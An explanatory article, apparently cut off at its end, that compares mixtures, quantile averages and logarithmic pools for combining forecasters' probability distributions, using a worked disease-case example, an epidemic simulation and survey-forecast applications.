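# Combining forecasters' probability distributions: when to use a mixture and when to average into one distribution

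## Forecast distributions and the ways to merge them

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible values of an unknown quantity instead of naming one value. Forecasters usually produce different distributions, but the person who consults them often needs just one. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, give the examples of a panel of climate experts who must write a single report for a government and a jury that must agree on the facts of a case. Statisticians call the task of merging the distributions opinion pooling or forecast combination, and they have not settled on a method. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, list ten pooling rules, including two they do not recommend (adopting one forecaster's distribution and ignoring all of them), and warn that different rules can lead to very different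 results.

*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) begins its history of the field with Francis Galton, who found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was remarkably close to the true weight. Galton was merging single numbers, which is easier than merging distributions because the average of two distributions can be defined in several ways.

Suppose two forecasters predict how many cases of a disease a region will have next month. Forecaster A gives a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. Forecaster B gives one with mean 120 and standard deviation 5. These two distributions come from the epidemiology article *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023), and *Multi-Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton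 and colleagues, 2026) reuses them. The example is simple enough to work through by hand, and the forecasters disagree enough for the choice of merging rule to matter.

### Reading a forecast distribution

A density is a curve whose area over any range of values equals the probability of that range. A's density peaks at 100, at a height of about 0.04. B's peaks at 120 and is twice as tall, because it is half as wide and both curves have a total area of 1.

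The cumulative distribution function, written F(x), gives the probability that the quantity is x or lower. At 110 cases it is 0.84 for A and 0.02 for B, so A gives a 16% chance of more than 110 cases and B gives a 98% chance.

Quantiles come from reading the same curve in the other direction, from probability to value. The quantile at level θ, written F⁻¹(θ), is the value that the quantity has probability θ of falling at or below. A's quantiles at the 5% and 95% levels are 83.6 and 116.4, and B's are 111.8 and 128.2. Each pair bounds a 90% interval, and the two intervals overlap only between 111.8 and 116.4.

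Either distribution may be a posterior, which is what the forecaster believes after considering evidence. Forecaster A might have started with a vague idea of next month's cases (the prior) and narrowed it using hospital reports. Ideally, the group would compute one posterior from everybody's evidence. Koliander and colleagues point out that the individual posteriors are generally not enough for this, and that the group also needs the priors, how probable each forecaster's data would be under each possible value, and how much the forecasters' data depend on one another. A pooling rule can work without this extra information, which is much of its appeal.

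Forecasters are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often events happen. If B issues a 90% interval every month for years, about 90% of the counts should fall inside. If only 60% do, B is overconfident and the distributions are too narrow. If nearly all do, B is underconfident. Sharpness is how narrow a distribution is, regardless of what happens. B is sharper than A, but a single month's count could not show whether that sharpness is justified. Howerton and colleagues cite the usual standard for a good forecast, "maximize sharpness, subject to calibration".

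The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, puts both qualities into one penalty. If y is the count that actually occurs, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx,

where 1[x ≥ y] is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. The penalty grows with the gap between the forecaster's cumulative curve and that step, lower scores are better, and a forecaster does best in expectation by reporting honestly. If 110 cases occur, A's penalty is 6.0 and B's is 7.3. Both centres missed by ten cases, but B was surer. A bare guess of 100, with no spread at all, would cost 10.

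### Three rules applied to the same pair

Each rule gives every forecaster a non-negative weight, and the weights add up to 1. With two equally weighted forecasters, w₁ = w₂ = ½.

The mixture, or linear opinion pool, averages probabilities at each value of the quantity:

f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x), or equivalently F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x).

For A and B, the result has two humps, a low one near 100 and one about twice as high near 120, with a shallow dip around 108. Its mean is 110, and its standard deviation of 12.7 is larger than either forecaster's because it also reflects the distance between their means. The rule works like tossing a coin to decide which forecaster to believe, then drawing from that forecaster's distribution. Shandross and colleagues likewise interpret each weight as the probability that its forecast is the true one.

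The quantile average, or Vincent average, takes the mean of the forecasters' values at each probability level:

F⁻¹(θ) = w₁F₁⁻¹(θ) + w₂F₂⁻¹(θ).

A normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ has θ-quantile μ + σz(θ), where z(θ) is the θ-quantile of the standard normal. Averaging the quantiles of two normal forecasts, 100 + 10z(θ) and 120 + 5z(θ), gives 110 + 7.5z(θ), so the combined distribution is normal with mean 110 and standard deviation 7.5. More generally, when the forecasters' distributions differ only in location and scale, their quantile average has the same form as they do (Genest, 1992, *Vincentization Revisited*).

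The logarithmic pool multiplies the densities, each raised to its weight, and rescales:

f(x) = c · f₁(x)^w₁ · f₂(x)^w₂,

where the constant c makes the total probability 1. At equal weights this is the geometric mean of the two densities, rescaled. The logarithm of a normal density is a parabola that opens downwards, and the average of two such parabolas is another one, so the pool of A and B is again normal. To find which normal, take each forecaster's precision, which is 1 divided by the variance: 0.01 for A and 0.04 for B. The pool's precision is their average, 0.025, which means a variance of 40 and a standard deviation of about 6.3. Its mean weights each forecaster's mean by precision:

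(0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 120) / (0.01 + 0.04) = 116.

B therefore has four times as much influence as A on the location of the pool, even though their nominal weights are equal. *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling* (Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2023) gives the general result for the exponential family, a large class of standard distributions. The pool stays in the family, and its parameters, written in the right form, are weighted averages of the forecasters' parameters. The rule requires densities that overlap. If A ruled out every value that B allowed, the product would be zero everywhere and could not be rescaled into a distribution.

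| | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Central 90% interval | Probability of 110 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 100 | 100 | 10 | 83.6 to 116.4 | 84% |
| Forecaster B | 120 | 120 | 5 | 111.8 to 128.2 | 2% |
| Mixture | 110 | 113.3 | 12.7 | 87.2 to 126.5 | 43% |
| Quantile average | 110 | 110 | 7.5 | 97.7 to 122.3 | 50% |
| Logarithmic pool | 116 | 116 | 6.3 | 105.6 to 126.4 | 17% |

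With the same two forecasts and the same weights, the probability that cases will stay at or below 110 is 43%, 50% or 17%, depending on the merging rule. The shapes of the merged distributions also differ. The quantile average peaks at 110, a count that neither forecaster favoured, while the mixture is close to the bottom of its dip there, with about a third of the density. The two distributions have the same mean. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) shows that the simple averages of probabilities and of quantiles always share a mean, and that the quantile average is always the sharper.

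*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) describes the mixture and the logarithmic pool as by far the most studied rules. Both belong to a family that Koliander and colleagues call Hölder pooling. Each rule in the family raises the forecasters' densities to some power α, takes their weighted average, raises the result to the power 1/α and rescales it. Setting α = 1 gives the mixture, and the result approaches the logarithmic pool as α shrinks towards 0. The quantile average does not belong to this family because it does not combine the forecasters' densities at the same value.

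### Vertical and horizontal averaging

The mixture and the quantile average can both be constructed on a graph of the two cumulative curves, with the number of cases on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis. The mixture averages the two probabilities at each number of cases. At 110 cases, A's curve is at 0.84 and B's is at 0.02, so the mixture is at 0.43. The quantile average instead averages the two numbers of cases at each probability. A's curve reaches 0.5 at 100 cases and B's reaches it at 120, so the quantile average reaches it at 110. The logarithmic pool can't be constructed this way on the graph because it combines the densities and then has to rescale the result.

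Public health agencies run forecasting "hubs" that collect predictions from many teams, often as values at a fixed list of probability levels. In an example from Shandross and colleagues, each forecaster reports seven values, at levels from 1% to 99%. An analyst can average these horizontally as they are. To average vertically, the analyst must first interpolate each team's cumulative curve to get probabilities at common values, because the teams' reported values do not line up.

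Horizontal averaging began with Vincent's (1912) *The Function of the Vibrissae in the Behavior of the White Rat*, a study of how rats use their whiskers in a maze. Vincent wanted one learning curve for each group, but some rats might master a maze in ten trials and others in forty. Averaging them trial by trial would combine the late, practised runs of fast learners with the early mistakes of slow ones, and the resulting curve would resemble neither. Vincent divided each rat's record, up to the point of mastery, into the same number of stages (say ten), averaged the results within each stage, and then averaged across rats at each stage. The quantile average uses the same idea of matching individuals by how far along they are, though Vincent's curves recorded time and errors rather than probability distributions.

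The psychologist Roger Ratcliff later described the method formally, and researchers who study response times now call it vincentizing. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* shows its appeal using five people whose error rates climb equally steeply as problems get harder, but from different starting points. Averaging their curves vertically produces one that climbs more gently than any of the five, while averaging them horizontally reproduces the middle person's curve exactly. It also cautions that this advantage may be largely illusory outside simple cases. A psychologist averaging these curves wants to describe a typical person, whereas a hospital planner wants to predict next month's cases. For the planner, a gentler curve may accurately reflect how little the forecasters jointly know.

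The statistician Mervyn Stone gave the mixture the name "opinion pool" in 1961. He had in mind a group that must make a joint decision, agrees on how good each result would be and disagrees only about the probabilities. Christian Genest and colleagues worked out the distinctive properties of the logarithmic pool in the 1980s. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) classified the proposed solutions and included an annotated bibliography of the literature, which was already large.

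### What "averaging the posteriors" can mean

People who combine forecasts often say that they average the posteriors, but the phrase is ambiguous. Taken literally, it means adding up the posterior densities and dividing by their number, which produces the mixture, including any separate humps. Bayesian model averaging does the same with unequal weights. The analyst fits several models to the same data and averages their posterior densities, weighting each by the probability of its model. *Optimal Linear Opinion Pools* likewise derives weights for a linear pool of posteriors reported by Bayesians who have different data.

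"Averaging the posteriors" can also mean averaging their means and standard deviations. For A and B, that gives a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 7.5, which is the quantile average. A third meaning is averaging the logarithms of the densities, which gives 116 and 6.3. Because the phrase covers all three operations, two people can argue for some time about whether averaging preserves disagreement before they notice that they mean different operations.

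The same mistake is possible when forecasts are stored as lists of random draws. Putting equal numbers of A's and B's draws into one list gives the mixture. Sorting each list, pairing the draws by rank and averaging each pair gives the quantile average. Pairing the draws at random and averaging each pair gives a normal distribution with mean 110 and standard deviation 5.6, which matches none of the three rules. This is the distribution of the average of two independent quantities, one following A's forecast and the other B's, but both forecasters were predicting the same quantity.

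From here on, "mixture" means the average of the forecasters' probabilities or densities at each value. "Single averaged distribution" means either a quantile average or a logarithmic pool, as defined above, because each produces one blended distribution that lies between the forecasters' own.

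## Working out why the forecasters disagree

Forecaster A expects about 100 cases of the disease next month and forecaster B expects about 120. They may hold different theories of the disease, they may share a theory that one of them fitted with small errors, or B may have seen hospital reports that A has not. Each of these situations could produce the same two forecasts, yet each calls for a different combined forecast. Howerton and colleagues argue that when track records are not enough to choose a combination rule, the choice should be based on a hypothesis about why the forecasts differ.

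### Rival hypotheses

Suppose A's model has people keep their immunity after an infection, while in B's model immunity fades within months. One model is right, and the person combining the forecasts does not know which. The law of total probability then gives the answer:

P(X ≤ x) = P(A is right) · P(X ≤ x if A is right) + P(B is right) · P(X ≤ x if B is right) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x).

This is exactly the mixture, with the probabilities of the two models as its weights. Its standard deviation of 12.7 corresponds to a variance of 162.5, which is the average of the forecasters' own variances (62.5) plus the variance of their means (100). Most of the uncertainty is therefore about which model is right, and better data on other parts of either model would not remove it. A single averaged distribution leaves out the variance of the means.

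The derivation needs a complete list of hypotheses. If a third theory is right, the mixture can miss as badly as A and B do. The derivation also needs each forecast to assume that its own hypothesis is true, and people seldom report forecasts like that. If A has widened the forecast to allow for B's theory, A's forecast is already a mixture, and mixing it with B's counts B's theory twice.

Dietrich and List argue that linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a good use of evidence. This seems right for people's overall opinions, which are what they discuss. But when forecasts really are conditional on rival hypotheses, linear pooling follows from the law of total probability, which is as good an evidential justification as any rule could have.

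### Noisy reports of one distribution

Now suppose that all the forecasters have the same data and the same theory, and differ only because each makes small independent errors. There is one correct distribution given the evidence, a normal with mean m and standard deviation s. Forecaster i gets the spread right but misplaces the centre by an error eᵢ, which averages zero and has variance t². The forecaster's θ-quantile is m + eᵢ + s·z(θ), so the quantile average of n forecasters is

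m + ē + s·z(θ),

where ē is the mean of the errors and has variance t²/n. As n grows the errors cancel and the quantile average approaches the correct distribution. The logarithmic pool gives the same result here because the forecasters' spreads are equal. The mixture instead adds the errors to the forecast as if they were uncertainty about the disease. With s and t both equal to 10, its standard deviation approaches 14.1 as forecasters join, when it should be approaching 10.

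The advantage is less clear for small groups, because the average centre still contains some error. Someone who knows nothing else about m should therefore use a variance of s² + t²/n. The mixture's variance is s² + t²(n − 1)/n on average. With two forecasters both formulas give 150, so the mixture is about as wide as it should be and the quantile average, at 100, is too narrow. With ten forecasters the correct variance is 110, compared with 100 for the quantile average and 190 for the mixture. Noise is therefore a strong reason to average quantiles only when the panel is large.

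Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, doubt that noise is often the main reason human forecasters disagree. They think differences in what people know, and in which parts of it they use, usually matter more. The noise explanation assumes that everyone applies the same procedure to the same data and makes many small mistakes. It fits computer models better, at least when the models share a structure and differ only in an estimated parameter.

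### Private information

Forecasters who reason perfectly will still disagree if they have seen different evidence. They may also agree when the group should believe something else.

In a simple example, everyone starts with the same prior for an unknown quantity X, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each of two forecasters then receives a separate measurement of X with independent normal noise of variance 1, and both measurements happen to be 2. The posterior precision is the sum of the prior and measurement precisions, and the posterior mean is the precision-weighted average of the prior mean and the measurement. Each forecaster's posterior therefore has precision 1 + 1 = 2 and mean (0 + 2)/2 = 1, so each reports a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/2.

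Someone who saw both measurements would have a distribution for X with precision 3, mean (0 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4/3 and variance 1/3. The mixture, the quantile average and the logarithmic pool all return the shared report unchanged, with mean 1 and variance 1/2. They give an 8% chance that X is negative, but the forecasters' combined evidence supports only 1%.

The forecasters' densities do contain the right answer, but averaging does not extract it. Each report is the prior multiplied by the likelihood of one measurement. Multiplying the reports brings in both measurements but counts the prior twice, so the group has to divide by it once:

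f(x) = c · f₁(x) · f₂(x) / p(x),

where p is the shared prior and c rescales the total to 1. The precision is then 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, as it should be. Without the division, the result would have mean 1 and variance 1/4, too narrow and too close to the prior. Dietrich and List call rules of this type multiplicative pooling, and recommend them when all the evidence is private apart from a fixed common background.

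Averaging can also fail when the forecasters disagree. If the measurements were 2 and 1.5, the forecasters would report means of 1 and 0.75, but the mean given both measurements would be 1.17, higher than either. Satopää (2017) proves more generally, in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, that if forecasters use different information accurately, an aggregate that always stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecast is never efficient in practice, meaning it always loses or distorts some of what they know. For yes-or-no events, this is the usual argument for extremizing.

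Whether to go beyond the individual reports depends on whether the forecasters saw the same evidence, which can't be determined from the reports alone. Satopää and colleagues show this with a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. Each gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin has two heads. The group's answer should also be 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips. Likewise, if both forecasters of X had read the same measurement, their shared report would already be correct.

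Forecasters with access to the same material may still use different information. For example, two people may watch the same campaign speech, one attending to its content and the other to the audience's reaction. Satopää and colleagues count this as a difference in information because the first person's forecast doesn't reflect the audience's reaction.

### Pooling the evidence instead of the distributions

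*Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions* (Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, 1995) describes the ideal way to combine private information: each expert shares all the data and background knowledge behind their opinion, and the decision maker applies Bayes's theorem to all of it. The paper adds that this is almost never possible. There may be too much data, companies keep some of it confidential, and experts often cannot say what their intuitions are based on.

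Dawid and colleagues define an expert strictly, as someone who shares the decision maker's outlook but knows more. A decision maker who heard from only one expert would therefore adopt that expert's probability, and two experts can differ only because they have different information. They prove that, under this definition, a linear pool that gives every expert a positive weight cannot be the right formula. The physics paper *Pooling Probability Distributions and the Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) makes the same distinction. A weighted average may suit experts who contradict each other and need a compromise, but not opinions that all derive from one joint distribution.

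If the evidence is unavailable, the next best answer is the distribution of the unknown quantity given the forecasts. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) describe this as the realistic aim in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, noting that forecasts usually carry much less information than the evidence behind them. In the example with two measurements, the forecasts lose no information because anyone who knows the prior can work back from a reported mean of 1 to a measurement of 2, but usually the evidence can't be recovered this way.

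Suppose the chance of an outbreak depends on whether the weather is cold and whether schools are open, and the four combinations are equally likely. One forecaster knows only whether it is cold, and the other knows only whether schools are open. The two columns below give the outbreak probabilities for two possible diseases.

| | First disease | Second disease |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, schools open | 60% | 80% |
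| Cold, schools closed | 40% | 20% |
| Mild, schools open | 40% | 20% |
| Mild, schools closed | 20% | 40% |

For both diseases, the weather forecaster reports 50% when it is cold and 30% when it is mild, and the schools forecaster reports 50% when schools are open and 30% when they are closed. When both report 50%, it must be cold and schools must be open, so the right combined probability is 60% for the first disease and 80% for the second. No formula that uses only the two reports can give both answers. Satopää and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that the best combination can depend on fine details of who knows what, and they doubt anyone will ever know those details precisely.

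### Treating the forecasts as data

A decision maker can also treat the forecasts as observations. A thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature because some readings are more likely than others at each temperature, and a forecast can be evidence in the same way. The decision maker starts with a prior p(x), works out how probable the forecasters' reports would be for each possible value of X, and applies Bayes's theorem:

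p(x given the reports) = c · p(x) · P(these reports, if X = x).

Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, calls this the supra-Bayesian approach and contrasts it with the linear opinion pool. In principle, the supra-Bayesian approach covers every cause of disagreement, because the last factor, the likelihood, can describe noise, bias and shared evidence. Different assumptions about the likelihood lead to different rules. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, derive a linear pool for a decision maker who specifies only the average report to expect from each expert and imposes a consistency condition. They derive a product rule for a decision maker who instead treats the experts as independent given the outcome.

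Peter Morris developed the approach in the 1970s. His *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977) proves that a decision maker who consults one calibrated expert should multiply the expert's density by the decision maker's own prior and rescale. Dawid and colleagues' decision maker instead adopts the expert's opinion as it stands, because they make a different assumption about how the expert's knowledge relates to the decision maker's. Suppose the decision maker's prior has mean 0 and variance 1 and the expert reports mean 1 and variance 1/2. Multiplying gives a mean of 2/3 and a variance of 1/3, which is correct if the expert's report rests entirely on evidence the decision maker lacks. If the expert started from the same prior and added one measurement, multiplying counts the prior twice, and the right answer is the expert's own report. Robert Clemen objected in *Calibration and the Aggregation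 of Probabilities* (1986) that Morris's rule gives the decision maker no way to express this dependence. He argued that calibrating the expert properly brings back the difficult likelihood that Morris had hoped to avoid.

That likelihood is hard to specify because it must give a probability to every combination of reports at every possible value of X. Even if each report is reduced to its centre and all errors are normal, ten forecasters require ten biases, ten error variances and 45 correlations. If the panel has never forecast together, there are no data from which to estimate them. Robert Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) builds correlated errors into a normal model and finds that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to the correlations.

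The two measurements of X show how sensitive. If the correlation between their errors is 0, the combined mean is 1.33 and the variance is 0.33. At a correlation of 0.5 these become 1.14 and 0.43, and at 1 they are back to 1 and 0.5, the single forecaster's report. More generally, m measurements of equal quality whose errors all have correlation ρ with one another are worth

k = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

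independent ones. If ρ = 0.5, ten are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. Jacobs derives equivalences of this kind for experts, and Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, find that the value of consulting one more source can fall off rapidly. High correlation is also normal among experts, who often have the same training and read the same sources. Morris considered this one of the biggest obstacles to combining their judgements, according to Zellner, Abbas and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*.

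Most people who combine forecasts therefore fall back on a simple rule. This can be sensible if they know which kind of disagreement dominates. A simulation can show how much the kind of disagreement matters, because the experimenter decides why the forecasts differ.

### A simulated epidemic with known causes of disagreement

Howerton and colleagues simulated a disease in a population of 1,000 people, all susceptible at the start. Four models predicted two quantities for the next 52 weeks: the total number of infections and the largest number in a single week. Each model had a different average transmission rate (1.2, 1.4, 1.6 or 1.8), with some uncertainty around it.

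The structural question was whether immunity wanes. If it does, recovered people become susceptible again after 26 weeks on average; otherwise, nobody catches the disease twice. The researchers tried three arrangements: all four models left waning out, two of the four included it, or every model gave the two possibilities equal probability. They ran each model 100,000 times, turned its results into a forecast distribution and combined the four distributions with equal weights, once as a mixture and once as a quantile average.

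They then set up ten possible truths to score the forecasts against, pairing each of five transmission rates (the four models' averages and the mean of those four) with waning and with no waning. For each truth, they generated 1,000 outcomes and scored both combined forecasts by CRPS.

Waning greatly affected total infections. Without it, the total could not exceed 1,000. With it, the disease either died out after the first wave, with 500 to 1,000 infections, or became established and caused 1,500 to 2,000. When the models disagreed about waning, the mixture kept a hump in each of those ranges, while the quantile average moved the upper hump down to between 1,000 and 1,500, which lies between the two outcomes the models predicted. The mixture scored better in 84% of the simulated outcomes. The two rules produced similar distributions in the two arrangements where all the models handled waning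 in the same way. In one of those arrangements, every model allowed for both possibilities, so the mixture's advantage came from keeping the structural disagreement between models, not from structural uncertainty itself.

Waning hardly affected the weekly peak, because the largest wave came before anyone had lost immunity. The forecasts differed mainly because of their transmission rates, and the quantile average scored better in 54% of outcomes. When the true rate was the mean of the four models' rates, so that the models were scattered around the truth, it scored better in 71%. This was the case for two of the ten truths, which implies that the rules split the other eight about evenly.

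The 84% is good evidence for the mixture when models disagree about structure, whereas 54% is close to a tie. All these figures are win rates, so they don't measure the size of the advantage. The simulation also made the task easier for both rules, because every truth lay within the range that the models covered and came from the same type of model. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that real epidemics are unlikely to meet these conditions.

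A mixture suited the same four models' forecasts of total infections, but a quantile average suited their forecasts of the peak slightly better. A panel's disagreement therefore needs a separate diagnosis for each quantity it forecasts.

### Describing opinion and interpolating between conditions

Sometimes the aim is to report what a group believes. If half the epidemiologists in a country agree with A and half agree with B, the equal mixture describes their opinion. A quantile average centred on 110 would describe a view that none of them holds. The mixture can describe their opinion accurately even if they are wrong about the disease, so poor calibration does not count against it. However, it may mislead readers who take it for a forecast.

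Interpolation involves distributions for different quantities. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) gives the example of a plume of pollution drifting downwind. In the standard model, the plume's sideways spread at x kilometres is axᵇ, where a and b are poorly known positive constants. Experts have given distributions for the spread at 10 km and at 20 km, and someone needs one for 15 km.

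Say the spread has mean 1.0 km and standard deviation 0.2 km at a distance of 10 km, and mean 1.8 km and standard deviation 0.4 km at 20 km. An equal mixture has a standard deviation of 0.51 km, which would wrongly make the spread more uncertain at 15 km than at 20 km, when uncertainty should grow with distance. An equal mixture has a larger standard deviation than either distribution whenever the squared difference between their means is more than twice the difference between their variances. The quantile average has a mean of 1.4 km and, if the two distributions are normal, a standard deviation of 0.3 km, both reasonable values for 15 km.

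The mixture fails because it assumes that one of the two distributions is the true one, and neither the 10 km nor the 20 km distribution describes the plume at 15 km. The quantile average works because the same unknown constants, a and b, govern the plume at every distance. If they are larger than expected, the plume will be wide at both 10 km and 20 km, so a high value at one distance should be matched with a high value at the other. Cooke, otherwise a critic of quantile averaging, recommends it for interpolating between distributions but not for combining experts.

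### Diagnosing a real panel

A few questions separate the causes in most cases.

| Question | If the answer is yes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Do the forecasts concern different conditions, such as two distances? | Interpolation | Average the quantiles |
| Is the aim to report what a group believes? | Description | Use a mixture |
| Would the forecasts change if the forecasters exchanged all their data and reasoning? | Private information | Arrange the exchange and ask again |
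| Can the forecasters name an assumption that divides them, and is a value midway between their forecasts less plausible than either forecast? | Rival hypotheses | Use a mixture |
| If one forecaster repeated the work from scratch, might the new answer differ from the old one by as much as the forecasters differ now? | Noise | Use a quantile average or logarithmic pool |

Exchanging information is worth trying before applying any rule. Dietrich and List note that discussion can remove differences in what group members know. If A and B still disagree after reading each other's hospital reports, private information is unlikely to be the reason, and their discussion will probably have revealed any assumption they disagree on. The equivalent for computer models is to run them all on the same data.

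The midpoint question is useful because people can often answer it without knowing any statistics. When two teams estimate the same transmission rate from different samples, the most plausible value lies between their estimates. But if the teams disagree about whether immunity wanes, an epidemic halfway between their forecasts might not fit either theory.

Most panels disagree for several reasons at once. Howerton and colleagues suggest grouping forecasts that rest on similar assumptions, and using one rule within the groups and another across them. Suppose three teams leave out waning immunity and forecast 850, 900 and 950 infections, while a fourth includes it and forecasts 1,700, each with a standard deviation of 60. The first three seem to differ because of estimation error, so their quantile average, centred on 900 with the same standard deviation, can represent that group. A mixture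 then combines this average with the fourth team's forecast. Averaging the quantiles of all four would centre the distribution on 1,100, which every team considers very unlikely.

Grouping the forecasts into schools also changes the weights. An equal mixture of the four separate forecasts gives waning a probability of 25% only because one team in four modeled it. In a mixture of the two schools, the weight on waning should be the probability that immunity wanes. The number of teams in each school is poor evidence of that probability, particularly if teams copied the assumption from one another.

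Sometimes the reason for the disagreement remains unclear, for instance because the teams have not published their assumptions. The decision maker can then compute the combined forecast both ways and check whether the decision changes. Suppose a hospital can cope with 125 of the cases that A and B are forecasting. The chance of exceeding that number is 8% under their mixture and 2% under their quantile average. A manager who opens another ward whenever the risk is above 5% needs to know why A and B disagree, but one who acts only above 10% can leave the ward closed under either method.

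## Averaging probabilities: the mixture

A mixture is the right combination when the forecasters hold rival hypotheses, one of which is correct, but people use it far more widely. Knüppel and Krüger (2021), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, call it the most popular way to combine density forecasts. It is easy to compute and has a consistency property that other rules lack. Its main drawback is that it is too wide when each forecaster is calibrated.

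### Computing a mixture

Forecaster A gives a 16% chance of more than 110 cases and forecaster B gives 98%, so at equal weights the mixture gives 57%.

An analyst can sample from a mixture by picking a forecaster at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and drawing a value from that forecaster's distribution. Storing the forecaster's name with each draw lets the analyst see whose forecast produces the extreme outcomes.

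The same procedure works when each forecast covers several quantities, as long as all the values in a draw come from the same forecaster. Taking cases from A and hospital admissions from B would pair a small epidemic with the hospital load of a large one. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, considers this versatility an advantage over quantile averaging, which mostly suits a single continuous quantity.

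Quantiles need more care, because the mixture's quantiles are not averages of the members' quantiles. The 5% quantile is the value q that solves

½F_A(q) + ½F_B(q) = 0.05.

There is usually no formula for q, but it always lies between the lowest and highest of the members' own 5% quantiles, here 83.6 and 111.8. Repeatedly halving that interval finds it quickly. At the midpoint, 97.7, A's cumulative probability is 41% and B's is almost zero, so the mixture's is 20%, which is too high. The next midpoint, 90.7, gives 9%, and the one after that, 87.1, gives 4.9%. The search converges on 87.2. With 10,000 draws from the mixture, sorting them in ascending order and taking the 500th gives an estimate of q without a search.

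Some teams simplify each forecast before mixing. *Combining Forecasts*, a paper on the UK government's website, describes fitting a normal distribution to each forecast and then mixing the fitted distributions with equal weights. Fitting a single normal distribution to the finished mixture would be worse, because it would erase any separate peaks.

### Splitting the variance

Call forecaster i's mean mᵢ and variance sᵢ², and let m be the weighted average of the means. If the sampling procedure picks forecaster i, the distance of the draw X from m has two parts:

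X − m = (X − mᵢ) + (mᵢ − m).

Square this and average it over forecaster i's distribution. The first part contributes sᵢ² and the second contributes (mᵢ − m)². The cross term disappears because X − mᵢ averages zero. Averaging over the forecasters then gives

variance of the mixture = Σ wᵢsᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − m)².

The first sum is the average variance within the forecasts, and the second is the variance of their means. For A and B, these are 62.5 and 100, which add up to the mixture's variance of 162.5, so disagreement between their means accounts for 62% of it.

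With two forecasters, the second sum equals w₁w₂(m₁ − m₂)², so doubling the gap between their means quadruples it. The sum measures only disagreement about means, so it is zero when two forecasters have the same mean but differ greatly in confidence.

### What a survey's average distribution means

Economists have averaged survey forecasts since 1969, when Victor Zarnowitz published combined distributions for US inflation and output growth. Respondents had divided their probability among ranges of possible values, and Zarnowitz averaged the resulting histograms. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs that survey as the Survey of Professional Forecasters and still publishes a mixture of the responses, as Knüppel and Krüger note. The European Central Bank does something similar with its own survey. *Combining Density and Interval Forecasts* (Wallis, 2005) proposed the mixture as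 the proper statistical model for these averages, so the variance split can be used to interpret them.

The split matters because economists want to know how uncertain the outlook is, and disagreement is the easiest thing to measure. In 1987 Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros distinguished "consensus", the closeness of the respondents' point forecasts, from "uncertainty", the spread of each respondent's own distribution. Suppose that in one quarter every respondent expects 2% inflation with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. In another quarter half of them expect 1.2% and half expect 2.8%, each with a standard deviation of 0.6. The published average has a variance of 1 in both quarters, but in the second, 0.64 of that comes from disagreement and only 0.36 from the respondents' own uncertainty. An economist who has only the variance of the average can't tell these cases apart and needs the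 individual responses.

In 2010, Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng modeled how well disagreement among forecasters measures their uncertainty. In their model, each forecaster's error is the sum of a common shock, such as an unexpected rise in oil prices, and an individual error. In a large panel, disagreement reflects the variance of the individual errors but not the common shock, which moves the outcome away from all the forecasts together. A typical forecaster's uncertainty is therefore disagreement plus the variance of the common shock, and disagreement is a good proxy only while that variance stays fairly stable.

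The published average distribution describes the uncertainty of someone who picks a respondent at random and adopts that person's forecast. It is wider than a typical respondent's distribution. It does not show how far the average point forecast is likely to miss. That error is usually smaller than a typical respondent's because individual errors partly cancel.

Krüger gives an example in which disagreement between forecasts rose temporarily during two crises. The example uses an equal mixture of two forecasts for a pair of US inflation measures, one built from the Philadelphia survey's average predictions and past errors, the other from a statistical model. Krüger measured the mixture's uncertainty by its expected penalty under a multivariate version of the CRPS. For the current quarter, disagreement accounted for 7% of that penalty on average, but for 47% at the end of 2008 and 52% in the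 second quarter of 2020. In both crises the survey correctly predicted lower inflation than the model did, because its respondents had news from within the quarter that the model lacked. The equal mixture still gave half its weight to the model's forecast. At a horizon of one year, where current news matters less, disagreement's average share was only 3%.

### Consistency across events

The mixture's probability for an event depends only on the forecasters' probabilities for that event. If A switches to a normal distribution with mean 105 and standard deviation 5, A's probability of more than 110 cases stays at 16%, so the mixture's stays at 57%. The quantile average's probability rises from 50% to 69%, and the logarithmic pool's falls from 83% to 69%, even though neither forecaster's probability for the event has changed.

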